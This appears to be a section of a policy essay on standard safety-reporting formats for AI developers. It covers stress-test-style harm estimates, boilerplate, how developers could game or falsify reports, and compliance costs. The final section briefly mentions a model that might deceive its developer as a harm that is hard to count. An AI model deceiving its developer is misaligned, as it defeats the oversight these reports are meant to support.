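Regulators could borrow a method from bank stress tests, in which every bank calculates its losses for the same hypothetical recession. Every AI developer would report one estimate of harm based on its own assumptions and another based on the regulator's assumption about how many criminals would try to misuse its model. The second estimate might be less realistic, but it would allow a fairer comparison between companies. This method can't compare developers on harms that have no estimate, so nobody should rank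 them on those harms.

### Boilerplate and gaming

People who fill in the same form every few months start copying their previous answers. In the OECD's first round, about a third of the reports relied on cross-references to their own earlier answers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* uses the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent boilerplate by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. Most rows in the results table also need a number, a name or a date, which leaves little room for padding. The safeguards entry is more open to boilerplate, so a reviewer could reject any text there that would be equally true of the developer's previous model. These measures remove most boilerplate from the table, but in a long argument only a careful reader will notice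 it.

Deliberate gaming is harder to stop. A developer that expects 160 losses could raise its limit to 170, so the table includes the date the board set the limit. The developer could also split ransomware into attacks by email and attacks through software flaws, and keep each below 150, so the regulator has to write the list of harms. Or the developer could hire a friendly reviewer, and the row on who paid the reviewer would reveal only the most obvious conflicts of interest.

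A common format can't show whether a developer has falsified its tests. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. Volkswagen's figures were correctly formatted. A regulator still needs the power to repeat tests, inspect records and punish false statements.

### Cost

Filling in a form takes little work if the company already knows the answers. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that its questionnaire takes three to four hours. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria.

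Most of the cost would come from producing estimates that developers don't already have. A large developer probably runs attack simulations and safeguard tests for catastrophic cyberattacks, but it has less reason to do so for harms as small as 30 extra losses. The regulator would have to limit the list to perhaps five to ten harms.

Lay summaries should be affordable. The European Commission's upper figure for drafting and translating a medical device summary is €70,000. At that price, ten a year would cost €700,000, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the level at which most of California's duties begin. For a start-up, both the cost and the wait for an outside reviewer could be serious burdens. It would help to let developers reuse recent tests and write shorter reports when little has changed, as Delaney and colleagues suggest. Cost is therefore a good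 reason to exempt small developers but a weak reason to exempt the largest.

### Fixing methods too early

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to turning safety cases into rigid rules, because each one is supposed to fit a particular system and change with it. The format therefore fixes only the fields, and developers can use any notation, test or line of reasoning in the full argument. The format should also have its own version number and review date so that it can be revised. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" for the same reason.

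But the choice of fields also favours methods that count harms. A yearly count with a limit works well for ransomware, badly for discrimination, and hardly at all for a model that might one day deceive its developer. Companies may put their effort into harms they can count, because an empty row looks bad, or leave the others out, because readers notice a number more than a blank. The format doesn't solve this, but a regulator could reduce the damage by requiring developers to begin the page with the harms they can't estimate.
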